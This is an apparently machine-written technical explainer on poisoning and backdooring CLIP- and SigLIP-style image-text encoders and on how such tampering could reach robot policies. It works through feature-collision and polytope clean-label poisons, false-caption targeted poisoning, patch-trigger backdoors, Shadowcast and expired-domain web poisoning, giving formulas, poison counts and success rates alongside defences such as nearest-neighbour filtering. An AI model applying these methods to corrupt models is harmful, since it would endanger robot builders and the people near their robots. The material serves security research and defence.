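# Poisoning and backdoors in CLIP-style image and text encoders, and their effects on robots

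## How CLIP-style encoders work, where robots use them, and who could tamper with them

CLIP-style encoders are pairs of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into lists of numbers called embeddings. Training puts the embedding of a mug photo close to that of the words "a photo of a mug" and far from that of "a photo of a dog". The encoders are named after CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers train them on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, and nobody checks each caption. Many robot builders download a trained encoder and add their own control software on top of it.

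That arrangement makes tampering possible. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what a model learns. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Researchers have studied both for years in image classifiers, where the harm is a wrong label. In a robot, more software sits between the embedding and the motors, and only experiments can show how much poisoning or a backdoor affects the robot's movements.

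### Two encoders and one shared space

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image and text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched the web for text containing any of 500,000 query terms and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The image encoder is either a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer like those used in language models. A single matrix multiplication maps each encoder's output into a common space, and rescaling the result to length one gives the embedding. The dot product of two embeddings is therefore the cosine of the angle between them, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means no similarity.

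At first the team had trained a network to predict each caption word by word, and it learned slowly. It proved much cheaper to ask only which caption belongs to which image. That is contrastive learning, and its loss, in the notation of the later SigLIP work, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

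Here $N$ is the number of pairs in one training batch (32,768 for CLIP), and $i$ and $j$ index the pairs. The vector $x_i=f(I_i)/\lVert f(I_i)\rVert$ is the embedding of image $I_i$, where $f$ is the image encoder with its projection and the double bars denote length. The vector $y_i=g(T_i)/\lVert g(T_i)\rVert$ is the embedding of text $T_i$, where $g$ is the text encoder. The positive number $t$, which the model also learns, controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch, and the second is the probability of the right image for caption $i$. The loss is called symmetric because it uses both. Lowering it pulls the embeddings of the $N$ true pairs together and pushes those of the $N^2-N$ mismatched pairs apart.

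Nothing in the formula checks that $T_i$ describes $I_i$. The encoders learn meaning only from the pairing. If someone pairs a picture of a mug with a caption about scissors, the loss rewards moving their embeddings closer together, just as it would for a correct pair. A learned link such as the one between the look of a mug and the word "mug" is usually called a cross-modal binding.

*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced SigLIP, which replaces the two batch-wide fractions with $N^2$ separate yes-or-no decisions. For every image and every caption in the batch, a sigmoid function turns $t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b$, where $b$ is a learned offset, into the probability that the two belong together. No decision depends on the other pairs in the batch, which saves memory and helps when batches are small. The "yes" labels still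 come only from the web pairing, so a false caption enters this loss as easily as it enters CLIP's.

Once trained, the encoders can classify images without labelled examples of the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user puts each candidate label into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds these sentences, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the system picks the label whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the picture's. The template matters because single words can be ambiguous (a boxer may be a dog or an athlete) and because web captions are rarely one word long. Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard benchmark with 1,000 object classes. That matched the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The user can change the labels without retraining.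 The label embeddings serve as the classifier's weights, so an error in either encoder can change the answer.

### What robots take from the encoder

The most direct use is in *TidyBot* (2023), a real mobile robot that picks things up off the floor. A language model first condenses the owner's examples into rules, such as putting light-colored clothes in the drawer and dark-colored clothes in the closet. The robot drives to the nearest object and takes a close-up picture, and CLIP classifies the object zero-shot into one of the few categories listed in the rules. The category determines where the robot puts the object and whether it places or tosses it. No later step checks CLIP's answer, so a wrong label sends the object to the wrong place.

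*CLIPort* (2021) controls a tabletop arm that follows instructions such as "pack the scissors", using a network with two streams. The semantic stream multiplies image features from CLIP's ResNet-50, element by element, with features from CLIP's sentence encoder, which makes use of the alignment between pictures and words. The spatial stream learns from scratch where things are, using color and depth images. The network combines the two streams to score every pixel, and the arm picks at the pixel with the highest score.

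*Simple but Effective* (Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues, 2021) describes EmbCLIP, a set of simulated agents trained mostly for navigation. The standard agent feeds image features from CLIP into a policy that learns how to use them, and it does not use CLIP's text encoder.

*OpenVLA* (2024) is a vision-language-action model, meaning a robot policy that maps camera images and an instruction to actions. It joins the features of SigLIP to those of DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. A small network called a projector converts the combined features into the input format of Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, which outputs the arm's next movement as seven tokens, one per dimension of the action. OpenVLA doesn't use SigLIP's text encoder either. A false caption in the pretraining data could corrupt the SigLIP half of the visual features, but not the DINOv2 half.

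The contrastive loss shapes the final embedding, one vector per image. TidyBot compares that vector with its labels, but CLIPort and EmbCLIP remove CLIP's last pooling layer and use the grid of features underneath, and OpenVLA takes 256 patch features from each of its encoders. An attack that moves the final embedding a long way may well move the underlying features too, but that needs testing, because a success rate for zero-shot classification only measures the effect on the final embedding. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, calls CLIP and SigLIP shared perception backbones whose vulnerabilities propagate to all downstream systems. This is a fair warning, but it is probably too strong as a description of every robot above.

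Newer systems have mostly moved from CLIP's image encoder to SigLIP's because SigLIP performs better. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a SigLIP 2 encoder averages 53.1 across the benchmarks and OpenAI's CLIP averages 49.8, with the same language model and image resolution. *π0.5* (2025), a policy for robots in unfamiliar homes, builds on the vision-language model *PaliGemma* (2024), which uses a SigLIP image encoder with 400 million parameters. Some newer systems still use CLIP's text encoder. *DINO-WAM* (2026), a robot model, pairs it with DINOv2 for vision, and *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) uses it to process instructions for every vision encoder in its comparison that lacks a paired text encoder. An attack on CLIP's image encoder cannot affect a robot that uses only CLIP's text encoder.

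A second camera does not necessarily provide an independent check on what a robot sees. The upgraded OpenVLA in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) passes the external view and the wrist view through the same SigLIP and DINOv2 networks, so a fault in those networks can affect both views.

### Frozen and fine-tuned encoders

A frozen encoder keeps its pretrained weights while the builder trains the rest of the system. CLIPort and EmbCLIP freeze their encoders, as do the 2026 comparisons of vision encoders for robot control. A fine-tuned encoder continues training on robot data. Earlier work on vision-language models had found that freezing usually gives better results, but *OpenVLA* found fine-tuning the vision encoder "crucial" for control. The paper speculates that the pretrained features lack the fine spatial detail a gripper needs.

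If the encoder is frozen, any behaviour an attacker has planted in it carries over to the robot intact. Fine-tuning might remove that behaviour, but it also gives whoever supplies the robot data a chance to tamper with the encoder.

*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes poor prospects for defending a frozen encoder without access to its weights, gradients or clean data. Someone who rents an encoder as a service is in that position. Robot researchers who download open weights can inspect them all, but they don't have the training data. Zhai and colleagues trained SigLIP on WebLI, a private collection of captioned web images, and DINOv2's developers used an unreleased, curated set of 142 million images.

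### The latent state

A single image is rarely enough to act on, so many agents keep a running summary of their situation. This summary, called the latent state, is the internal vector the agent uses to choose or plan its actions. EmbCLIP, for example, has a simple latent state of 512 values. When the agent is looking for an apple in a simulated house, CLIP converts the camera image at each step into a grid of features. A small network compresses the grid, mixes in a code for "apple" and produces 1,568 numbers. A recurrent unit combines these with the latent state from the previous step to produce a new one. One linear layer then turns the new state into scores for six actions: move ahead, turn left, turn right, look up, look down, or declare the apple found.

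A kitchen door that the agent passed four steps ago is gone from the current image, but a trace of it can remain in the 512 values and influence the next turn. The same is true of anything else the camera recorded earlier. Some robots also plan inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts how the latent state changes after each action.

### What the attacker changes, and when

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker controls. In targeted poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data, aiming to make the finished model err on one chosen input, such as a particular, unaltered photograph of a mug.

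A backdoor attack requires the attacker to change the training data or the weights before deployment, and someone to put a trigger in the model's input afterwards. The trigger can be a printed patch, an everyday object, a phrase in the instruction or a pose of the robot's own arm. The model should then do what the attacker wants when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent. Performance on inputs without the trigger is called clean accuracy. Attackers want it to be high because people won't use a model that fails ordinary tests.

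In a test-time adversarial attack, the attacker alters only the input and leaves the model unchanged. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) studies a version that needs no computing, in which a visitor leaves a sticker in the room with the name of an object printed on it. The attack exploits the fact that CLIP responds to written words in an image as well as to the objects in it. The sticker and a backdoor patch could look identical to a bystander, but the sticker relies on what CLIP learned from ordinary web data, while the patch works only if someone has tampered with the encoder.

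Papers report the attack success rate (ASR), how often an attack achieves its goal, which can't be interpreted without knowing the goal and the denominator. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, measure targeted poisoning by training 32 models and counting the share that mislabel the chosen image. Iranmanesh and Liu count simulated household episodes, using only the 59 of 1,199 in which they could separate the sticker's effect from the robot's ordinary failures. An ASR of 50% would mean that half of the training runs produced a compromised model in the first study, but that the same robot went wrong in half of the selected episodes in the second.

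### Three attackers

The web-data attacker plants material that a later training run will download. Public datasets such as LAION-5B are lists of web addresses with captions, and anyone training on them has to download the images, perhaps years after the list was published. By then some of the domains have expired. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that $60 would have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M. The buyer chooses which image each address returns but cannot change the captions or add or delete entries, so the buyer looks for captions that already suit the attack and replaces their images. Carlini and Terzis assume a stronger attacker, who can insert a small number of image-caption pairs and choose both the image and the caption. The first attacks on CLIP rely on that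 assumption. In both cases, the attacker does not control the training code, the weights or anything a robot builder does later.

An attacker who buys domains also needs to know which addresses are on the list. OpenAI released CLIP's weights but not its 400 million training pairs, and SigLIP's training set is also private. This attack therefore threatens encoders trained on public lists more directly than the checkpoints in the robots above. Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had used the attack by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one match in an older dataset, a domain squatter serving advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

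The checkpoint supplier provides the trained weights. This could be the original developer, someone who uploads a modified copy, or an intruder who replaces a file. NIST calls an attack through these weights model poisoning and notes that exposure grows as organisations rely more on pretrained models. The supplier can set every weight and choose the training data and objective, so there is no need to hide a few bad examples among millions of good ones. After the download, the supplier does not choose the robot's demonstrations, the layers the builder adds or the instructions the robot receives, and the planted behaviour has to survive all of them. Loading someone else's weights is routine in this field. For example, *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) took all four of its main vision encoders, including SigLIP, from a public software library. Nothing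 suggests that anything is wrong with those files.

Someone who contributes demonstrations can tamper with the data used to train the robot's policy. A demonstration records a correctly performed task as a sequence of camera images and actions, paired with an instruction, and the policy learns by imitating it. Open X-Embodiment, the source of OpenVLA's training data, pools more than 70 datasets from different laboratories. Contributors control the images, instructions and actions in their own recordings, so they could link a sight or phrase directly to a wrong movement without altering any captions on the web. They cannot change other people's recordings or the encoder's original pretraining. Whether their demonstrations can alter the encoder depends on whether the builderLets it keep training. CLIPort freezes the encoder, so bad demonstrations can corrupt only the layers around it, whereas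 OpenVLA retrains the encoder on the demonstrations along with the rest of the model.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that an attacker controls, so a single contributor matters more in a small dataset. CLIPort's real-world policy learned nine tasks from 179 image and action pairs, so one bad pair is 0.56% of the data. OpenVLA trained on 970,000 demonstrations, so one bad recording is about 0.0001%. *OpenVLA* did filter its data, but for compatible camera and arm setups, variety, and faults such as actions recorded as all zeros. It also dropped one large dataset for the last third of training because the model kept predicting its actions poorly. Dropping data for that reason would catch demonstrations that are hard to learn, but it could miss effective poison, since a poisoned demonstration works only if the model learns it.

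## Correctly labelled poisons that collide with a target in feature space

A careful reviewer would catch a photo of a mug labelled "scissors", but a clean-label poison gets through because its label is correct and the attacker has changed the image too little for most people to notice. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) demonstrates such poisons on ordinary image classifiers. It does not test a CLIP-style encoder, but its attack worked best when the builder froze a pretrained network's weights and trained only a small layer on top, a design that many robots use.

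The attack is a form of targeted poisoning. Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to label one photo of a fish, the target, as a dog. The attacker cannot alter the target, choose any labels or see the rest of the training data, but does know the pretrained network and its weights. Shafahi and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume this knowledge because many people reuse the same few public networks.

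### How one poison moves the boundary

The attacker starts from an ordinary dog photo, the base image $b$, and searches for a poison $p$:

$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert f(x)-f(t)\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert_2^2$$

Here $t$ is the target and $f(x)$ is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, a list of numbers that the last layer uses to pick a class. These numbers are the image's features, and they play the same role as an embedding. The first term is small when the features of $x$ are close to those of the fish. The second is small when the pixels of $x$ are close to those of the dog photo, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its weight. Deep networks are so nonlinear that one image can often make both terms small, so it looks like a dog but is close to the fish in feature space. Shafahi and colleagues call this a feature collision.

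A reviewer correctly labels the poison "dog", but a classifier trained only on clean data would classify it as a fish, so training adjusts the model to correct the error. If $f$ is frozen, only the last layer can change, and it divides feature space with a flat boundary. Training turns this boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the nearby fish usually ends up there too. The fish photo is not in the training set, so no training example pushes the boundary back.

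If the new boundary passes at a distance $m$ from the poison $p$, every point less than $m$ from $p$ in feature space is on the same side as $p$. The attack therefore succeeds whenever the target $t$ is that close to the poison, or $\lVert f(p)-f(t)\rVert_2<m$.

### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues froze all but the last layer of InceptionV3, a network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained that layer on 900 dog photos, 900 fish photos and one poison. They repeated this 1,099 times, each with a different test photo as the target, and the attack always succeeded. The median confidence in the wrong label was 99.6%. Accuracy on the other test photos fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the poison. An earlier method succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

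The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the data. That is a large change for one example in 1,801, and it depends on how many weights the layer has relative to the number of examples. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights, more than the number of training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison, as long as no two images were identical. With many more examples than weights, training may have to leave some examples misclassified, and the poison could be one of them. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success isn't generally achievable. They got 100% again, on 100 targets, after adding a third class with 900 cat photos, but the extra class also added weights, so the layer could still fit every example.

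### Why training every layer resists the attack

The second experiment used a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photos in ten classes. The network started from pretrained weights, but this time all its layers kept training. In the example that Shafahi and colleagues examined in detail, adding one poisoned frog image did not make the network classify the target airplane as a frog.

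Plots of the feature space show why. The poison lands beside the airplane only because of flaws in how the early layers process images. Full training on the poison with its correct label tends to repair those flaws, so the poison moves back among the frogs while the airplane stays where it was. The final boundary hardly turns.

To get around this, the team used about 50 poisons made from varied base images and blended a faint copy of the target into each one. This made it hard for the network to separate the target from all the poisons at once. The attack had a success rate of about 60% when turning birds into dogs, counting only cases in which the target received the intended label. For airplanes and frogs, it succeeded on 53% of randomly chosen targets and on 70% of the 50 airplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with least confidence. The boundary still moved by only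 a fraction of a degree, while the target's features shifted into the other class along with the poisons. A reviewer who knew what to look for might see the blended copy in some of the images, which weakens the claim that they look innocent.

### Surrounding the target when the network is unknown

A collision in one network's feature space need not be a collision in another's. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, dealt with this by surrounding the target with several poisons instead of placing each one on top of it. They proved that every linear classifier which gives the poisons $p_1,\dots,p_k$ the same label must also give that label to the target exactly when

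$$f(t)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j\,f(p_j),\qquad c_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{k}c_j=1$$

The coefficients $c_j$ are weights in an average, so the condition places the target's features inside a convex polytope, the solid shape whose corners are the poisons' features. If a linear classifier assigns all the poisons to one class, it also assigns the target to that class, because the region for a class contains the straight line between any two of its points and therefore everything the poisons enclose.

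The attacker doesn't have the victim's network, so they use several substitute networks to search for poisons whose polytope lies close to the target in every substitute's feature space at once. The coefficients can differ between networks, and the change to each pixel is capped. This constrains each image much less than a collision does, and the poisons show fewer visible traces of the target. The guarantee holds only if the target is inside the polytope in the victim's network, which the attacker can't check.

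Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned ship images among 500 CIFAR-10 training images (1%) and tried to get each of 50 frog images classified as a ship. They attacked eight network architectures with frozen features, two of which were not represented among the attacker's substitute networks. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time on any architecture, while the polytope attack came close to 50% or exceeded it on most. When the victim trained all its layers, a polytope in the last layer's features almost never worked. Building polytopes at several depths raised success above 60% on architectures represented among the substitutes, but GoogLeNet, which was not, remained very hard to attack.

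For attacks on robots, making a poison work across several encoders is mostly a fallback, since a builder who names a public encoder has already told the attacker which network to use. It could also matter for OpenVLA, where a poison would have to work in the feature spaces of both SigLIP and DINOv2.

### Removing poisons by their neighbours

These poisons have the label of one class and the features of another, so a defender can detect them by comparing the two. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, find the $k$ nearest neighbours of every training image in feature space and take a vote among their labels. If the image's own label doesn't win, they drop the image before training. For example, they drop a poison labelled "frog" if most of its neighbours are labelled "airplane". The poisons' labels also count in each other's votes,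 so $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons, which the defender doesn't know. In practice, a $k$ of one to two times the number of images in a class worked well.

The vote caught 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons while removing 0.6% of the clean images. Against the polytope attack, it caught all 510 poisons and removed 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded afterwards in either test. A simpler filter that drops the images farthest from the centre of their class caught only 395 of the 800 collision poisons. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately perturbed images, stopped 98.6% of the polytope attacks, but average test accuracy was 85%, compared with 94% for the same kinds of network without it.

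Peri and colleagues tested only sets of poisons that worked on an undefended network, so attacks that would have failed anyway don't inflate the rates. They did not test an attacker who knows about the vote and designs poisons to win it, and they warn that the defence may fail if poisons don't cluster near the target's class. The defence also needs enough clean images of that class. When the class was small, it worked less well until the team duplicated the class's images so that it had as many as the other classes had. Partition certificates give guarantees that don't depend on where the poisons lie.

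### What changes when the encoder is CLIP

Unlike the frozen experiment, in which Shafahi and colleagues held the image encoder fixed, CLIP's training updates the image encoder and uses captions instead of class labels.

Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a mug so that its features match those of a photo of scissors, and gives it the true caption "a mug on a desk". CLIP has no final classification layer whose decision boundary the poison could rotate. Its loss would instead pull the poison towards the caption, and the attack would succeed if the scissors photo moved towards "mug" too. But the image encoder could also learn to tell the two images apart, as AlexNet did, and the text encoder would be changing at the same time.

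Pretraining from scratch should be harder still to attack this way. AlexNet started from the weights that the attacker had used to make the poisons. A new CLIP starts from random weights, so it has no finished feature space to collide in, and the attacker would have to use a substitute. Fine-tuning a released CLIP is closer to the AlexNet experiment. These are inferences from the classifier results, and there seems to be no published test of feature collision in CLIP's own pretraining.

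Attackers who can write captions have an easier method than feature collision. They can pair an image with a false caption, as Carlini and Terzis did. *CleanCLIP* (2023) includes a backdoor attack that keeps the captions true and also needs no feature collision. The researchers added a small visible trigger to 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas, out of a dataset of about three million pairs. A CLIP model trained on this dataset can learn to associate the trigger with bananas.

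### Vision-language models with a frozen encoder

Models that answer questions about pictures are often trained with the image encoder fixed, as in the frozen experiment. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA-1.5, which uses a CLIP image encoder. They froze the encoder and fine-tuned the language model on 3,500 pictures with detailed descriptions, plus the poisons.

A Shadowcast poison might be a photo of Joe Biden paired with a text that describes him. The attacker changes the pixels slightly so that CLIP's features for the photo resemble those of a photo of Donald Trump. To do this, the attacker minimises the first term of the Poison Frogs formula and replaces the second term with a hard cap on the pixel changes. The language model learns to output "Joe Biden" when it receives Trump-like features, so it then does the same for real photos of Trump. Shadowcast used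 one model to describe each picture and another to rewrite the description so that it stressed the intended idea, because a caption that never mentions the idea makes a weak poison.

Poison Frogs targeted a single image, while Shadowcast targets every image of a given person or object. Xu and colleagues tested Shadowcast on 200 new photos per task and counted a success when the model's answer gave the false label and not the true one. With 50 poisons, 1.4% of the training data, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time at making the model confuse Trump and Biden, and more than 80% of the time at making it mistake a car's "check engine" light for a low-fuel light. The model's scores on two general benchmarks barely changed.

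In two further tasks, the attack aimed to change the opinions the model expressed, for instance by making it describe junk food as healthy. LLaVA-1.5 trained on clean data already described playing video games as good for physical health in about half of the test pictures, so the attack accounts for only part of a success rate above 50% on that task. Poisons made with a different vision-language model also worked on LLaVA-1.5, though less well, and the attack remained effective in three of the four tasks after the training images were compressed as JPEGs. The team did not test any defences.

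*CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change only the images in an existing dataset and not the captions, whereas Shadowcast's attacker writes the text. Its backdoor is meant to make a model write "dog" when it sees people in a picture that has the trigger, a faint pattern spread over the whole image. To poison a training picture, an image generator guided by CLIP repaints the most important part so that it carries features of a triggered picture. With 5% of the training data poisoned, four vision-language models wrote "dog" in 84 to 88% of their captions for triggered pictures.

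Guo and colleagues also tested five older clean-label attacks from image and video classification on the same models, and all scored below 15%. They argue that a classifier needs only enough information to pick a class, while a model that writes sentences uses much more of the picture, and the older poisons don't carry that much information. Shadowcast scored 56 to 66% in the same tests. Much of the difference may come from its control over the text, although the comparison was not designed to isolate that effect. Four attacks that replace captions with false ones reached 88 to 95% on captioning, which is consistent with the remark in *HalluProbe* (2026) that clean-label backdoors are generally weaker but stealthier.

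### Does a robot's policy fit the frozen case?

The closest thing to a robot's control layers that has been tested is a small network that scores pictures. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) attacked reward models, which learn from human preferences to rate the output of image generators. Each model had a frozen CLIP encoder, or a similar encoder called BLIP, with a small network trained from scratch on top. The attacker submits two pictures for a prompt, and human annotators choose the better one. One picture is altered so that it still looks good and ordinary, but its features collide with those of a picture showing something extra, such as strawberries when the prompt only asks for fruit. The other picture is worse. In a small blind study, annotators preferred the altered picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% of the altered pictures as odd.

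With 2% of the data poisoned, the CLIP-based reward model preferred pictures with the attacker's concept in 90 to 100% of test pairs across six goals, compared with 26 to 56% when trained on clean data. This is direct evidence that feature collision can corrupt a small network on top of a frozen CLIP encoder, although the attacker needed far more than one poison and access to the encoder's weights. Six statistical filters each caught fewer than 7% of the poisons when set to discard 1% of the clean data. The filters did not include the nearest-neighbour vote, which needs class labels that preference pairs don't have.

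No published experiment seems to have tried feature collision on a robot policy with a frozen encoder, so the step from reward models to robots is inference. The basic argument carries over. Suppose a policy $h$ turns features into a movement, and a change in the features changes the movement by at most $L$ times as much. Then

$$\lVert h(f(t))-h(f(p))\rVert\le L\,\lVert f(t)-f(p)\rVert$$

A policy trained to respond to the poison with a certain movement will respond to the target with nearly the same movement if the two are close enough in feature space. The "correct label" is a sensible action for the scene shown. For example, a recording might show an arm reaching across a clear table, in frames whose features match those of a table with a glass in the way. A person checking the recording would see nothing wrong. Policies trained on very little data, such as CLIPort's real-world policy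 with its 179 examples, look most exposed because a large network can fit every example.

Several things would make the attack harder than it was on InceptionV3. CLIPort's spatial stream, which doesn't use CLIP, could learn to separate the poison from the target even if CLIP's features can't. Against policies that use a grid of features, the poison would have to match the target at many positions instead of one. A robot also rarely sees the same image twice, so an attack on a single photo would be of little use, although Shadowcast suggests that poisons can cover a whole category. OpenVLA retrains its encoders, so it resembles the AlexNet experiment more than the one with a frozen InceptionV3. TidyBot trains nothing on top of CLIP, so there is no training step for this attack to poison.

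In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested clean-label poisoning on a policy that learns from demonstrations, but with a visible trigger and a small network trained from scratch. They added a red patch to some frames of a simulated car race in which the demonstrator was already accelerating. With 2.3% of all frames altered, the patch made the policy choose "gas" about 96% of the time, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. The poisoning barely affected normal driving.

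In their timing experiment, showing the patch at 100 random moments lowered the average score only from 833 to 795, because accelerating is often harmless. Showing it at moments when the policy was confident that some other action was right lowered the score to about −4,700. Similarly, a targeted poison that changes a robot's response to one view would do serious harm only if the robot saw that view when the wrong movement mattered.

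## Planting false image and caption pairs in pretraining data

False captions are a simpler way to corrupt CLIP than feature collision. If a photo of a mug appears in the training data with enough captions about knives, its embedding should end up close to that of "knife". Carlini and Terzis tested this on CLIP models they trained from scratch. They say the attack required no new technical ideas and that the main finding was how little poisoned data it needed.

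### The two kinds of poisoned pair

For targeted poisoning, the attacker chooses one image $x'$ and adds it to the training data many times, each time with a different caption about the wrong concept:

$$P=\{(x',c)\;:\;c\in C\}$$

Here $P$ is the set of poisoned pairs and $C$ is the set of captions, such as sentences about knives. Carlini and Terzis found captions by searching the training data for the target word. Some results fit poorly (a search for "basketball" also returns a caption about a basketball hoop on a rural house), but most fit, and the attack works despite the rest.

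For a backdoor, the attacker takes many different images $x_i$, pastes the same small patch $b$ onto each, and pairs them with captions $c_i$ about the target concept:

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\;c_i)\}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means "with the patch pasted on". The patch is the only thing these images share, so only the patch reliably predicts their captions. If the model learns that link, adding the patch should move any image's embedding towards the target concept, including images the attacker has never seen.

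### Why the image moves and the captions mostly stay

An ordinary classifier has fixed labels, so training on a mislabelled image can only move the image's embedding towards the wrong label. CLIP trains both an image encoder and a text encoder, so training can reduce the loss on a false pair by moving the image's embedding towards the caption's, the caption's towards the image's, or both. The attack works only if the image's embedding moves. Suppose a photo of a mug is paired with the caption "a knife on a wooden board". If only the caption's embedding moves, the embedding of the label "a photo of a knife" may hardly change, and the photo will still be classified as a mug.

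The attacker varies the captions so that training moves the image's embedding rather than the captions' embeddings. With a hundred captions and one image, moving the image's embedding improves all hundred pairs at once, while the text encoder would have to shift the embeddings of a hundred different sentences. Carlini and Terzis argue that moving the image is easier to learn. Captions copied from the training data are probably also harder to move because they still appear there with their real images. The target image came from outside the training set, so it has no correct pair to counteract the false ones.

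*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders* (2022) offers some support from experiments that fine-tuned an existing model. Poisoning moved the image embeddings further than the text embeddings, but the text encoder also contributed to the attack. The researchers froze one encoder at a time and searched for images by text. The best-placed target image ranked higher when they trained only the image encoder, but a target image appeared among the first few results more often when they trained only the text encoder. Carlini and Terzis also confirmed that an attacker can attack the text encoder, but they report results only for images.

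### A worked example with two captions

Suppose embeddings have just two dimensions. The mug photo has embedding $x=(1,0)$, the caption "mug" is $(1,0)$ and the caption "knife" is $(0,1)$. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.5, which corresponds to $t=1/\tau=2$ in CLIP's loss. Before the attack, the model gives "knife" the probability

$$p_{\text{knife}}=\frac{e^{0}}{e^{2}+e^{0}}=\frac{1}{8.389}\approx 0.12$$

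The attacker now pairs the photo with "knife". The loss for this pair is $-\log p_{\text{knife}}$, and its gradient with respect to the photo's embedding is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_j p_j\,y_j-y_{\text{knife}}\Big)=2\big[(0.881,\,0.119)-(0,\,1)\big]=(1.762,\,-1.762)$$

where $y_j$ is the embedding of caption $j$ and $p_j$ its probability. A gradient step of size 0.2 moves the photo to $(0.648,\,0.352)$, and rescaling to length one gives $(0.878,\,0.478)$. The new probability is

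$$p_{\text{knife}}=\frac{e^{2\times 0.478}}{e^{2\times 0.878}+e^{2\times 0.478}}\approx 0.31$$

A second step of the same size raises the probability to about 0.58, and the photo is now classified as a knife. If the first step had moved the caption instead of the photo, the probability would have reached only 0.21, and only for that caption. For a different knife caption, still at $(0,1)$, it would have stayed at 0.12.

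The example moves one embedding by itself, but real training changes weights that all images share, and training on thousands of correctly captioned mugs counteracts the poison through those weights. The example also uses only the half of the loss that picks a caption for an image, compares two captions where Carlini and Terzis had batches of 1,024, and uses an arbitrary step size. It shows which direction the poison moves the embedding, but only experiments can show how many poisoned pairs are enough for the attack to work.

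### How few poisons were enough

Carlini and Terzis trained models with CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of 3 million captioned web images. With three poisoned pairs, 0.0001% of the data, the model gave the target image the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000 ImageNet labels, 40% of the time. On a set of 15 million pairs from the photo site Flickr, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. Earlier targeted attacks on semi-supervised classifiers, which learn from a mix of labelled and unlabelled images, required poisoning about 0.1% of the data. None of the poisoned models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

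The backdoor needed more poisoned pairs. With 300, or 0.01% of the pretraining data, the attack success rate was 50%. This rate is the share of images with the patch that get the target label in zero-shot classification.

Carlini and Terzis also trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder, using the embeddings of 50,000 labelled images. In the targeted attack, this classifier was vulnerable exactly when the zero-shot one was. In the backdoor attack the two could differ, and a model that failed in zero-shot use might be safe once someone had trained a classifier on it, which Carlini and Terzis could not explain. TidyBot uses CLIP zero-shot, while CLIPort and EmbCLIP train their own layers on its features. The 50% figure therefore applies more to a robot like TidyBot than to the other two.

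### Triggered images end up in one place

The backdoor moves the embeddings of patched images closer together. In a poisoned model, two unrelated images that both carried the patch had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 39 degrees. Two ordinary images had a similarity of about 0.1, or roughly 84 degrees.

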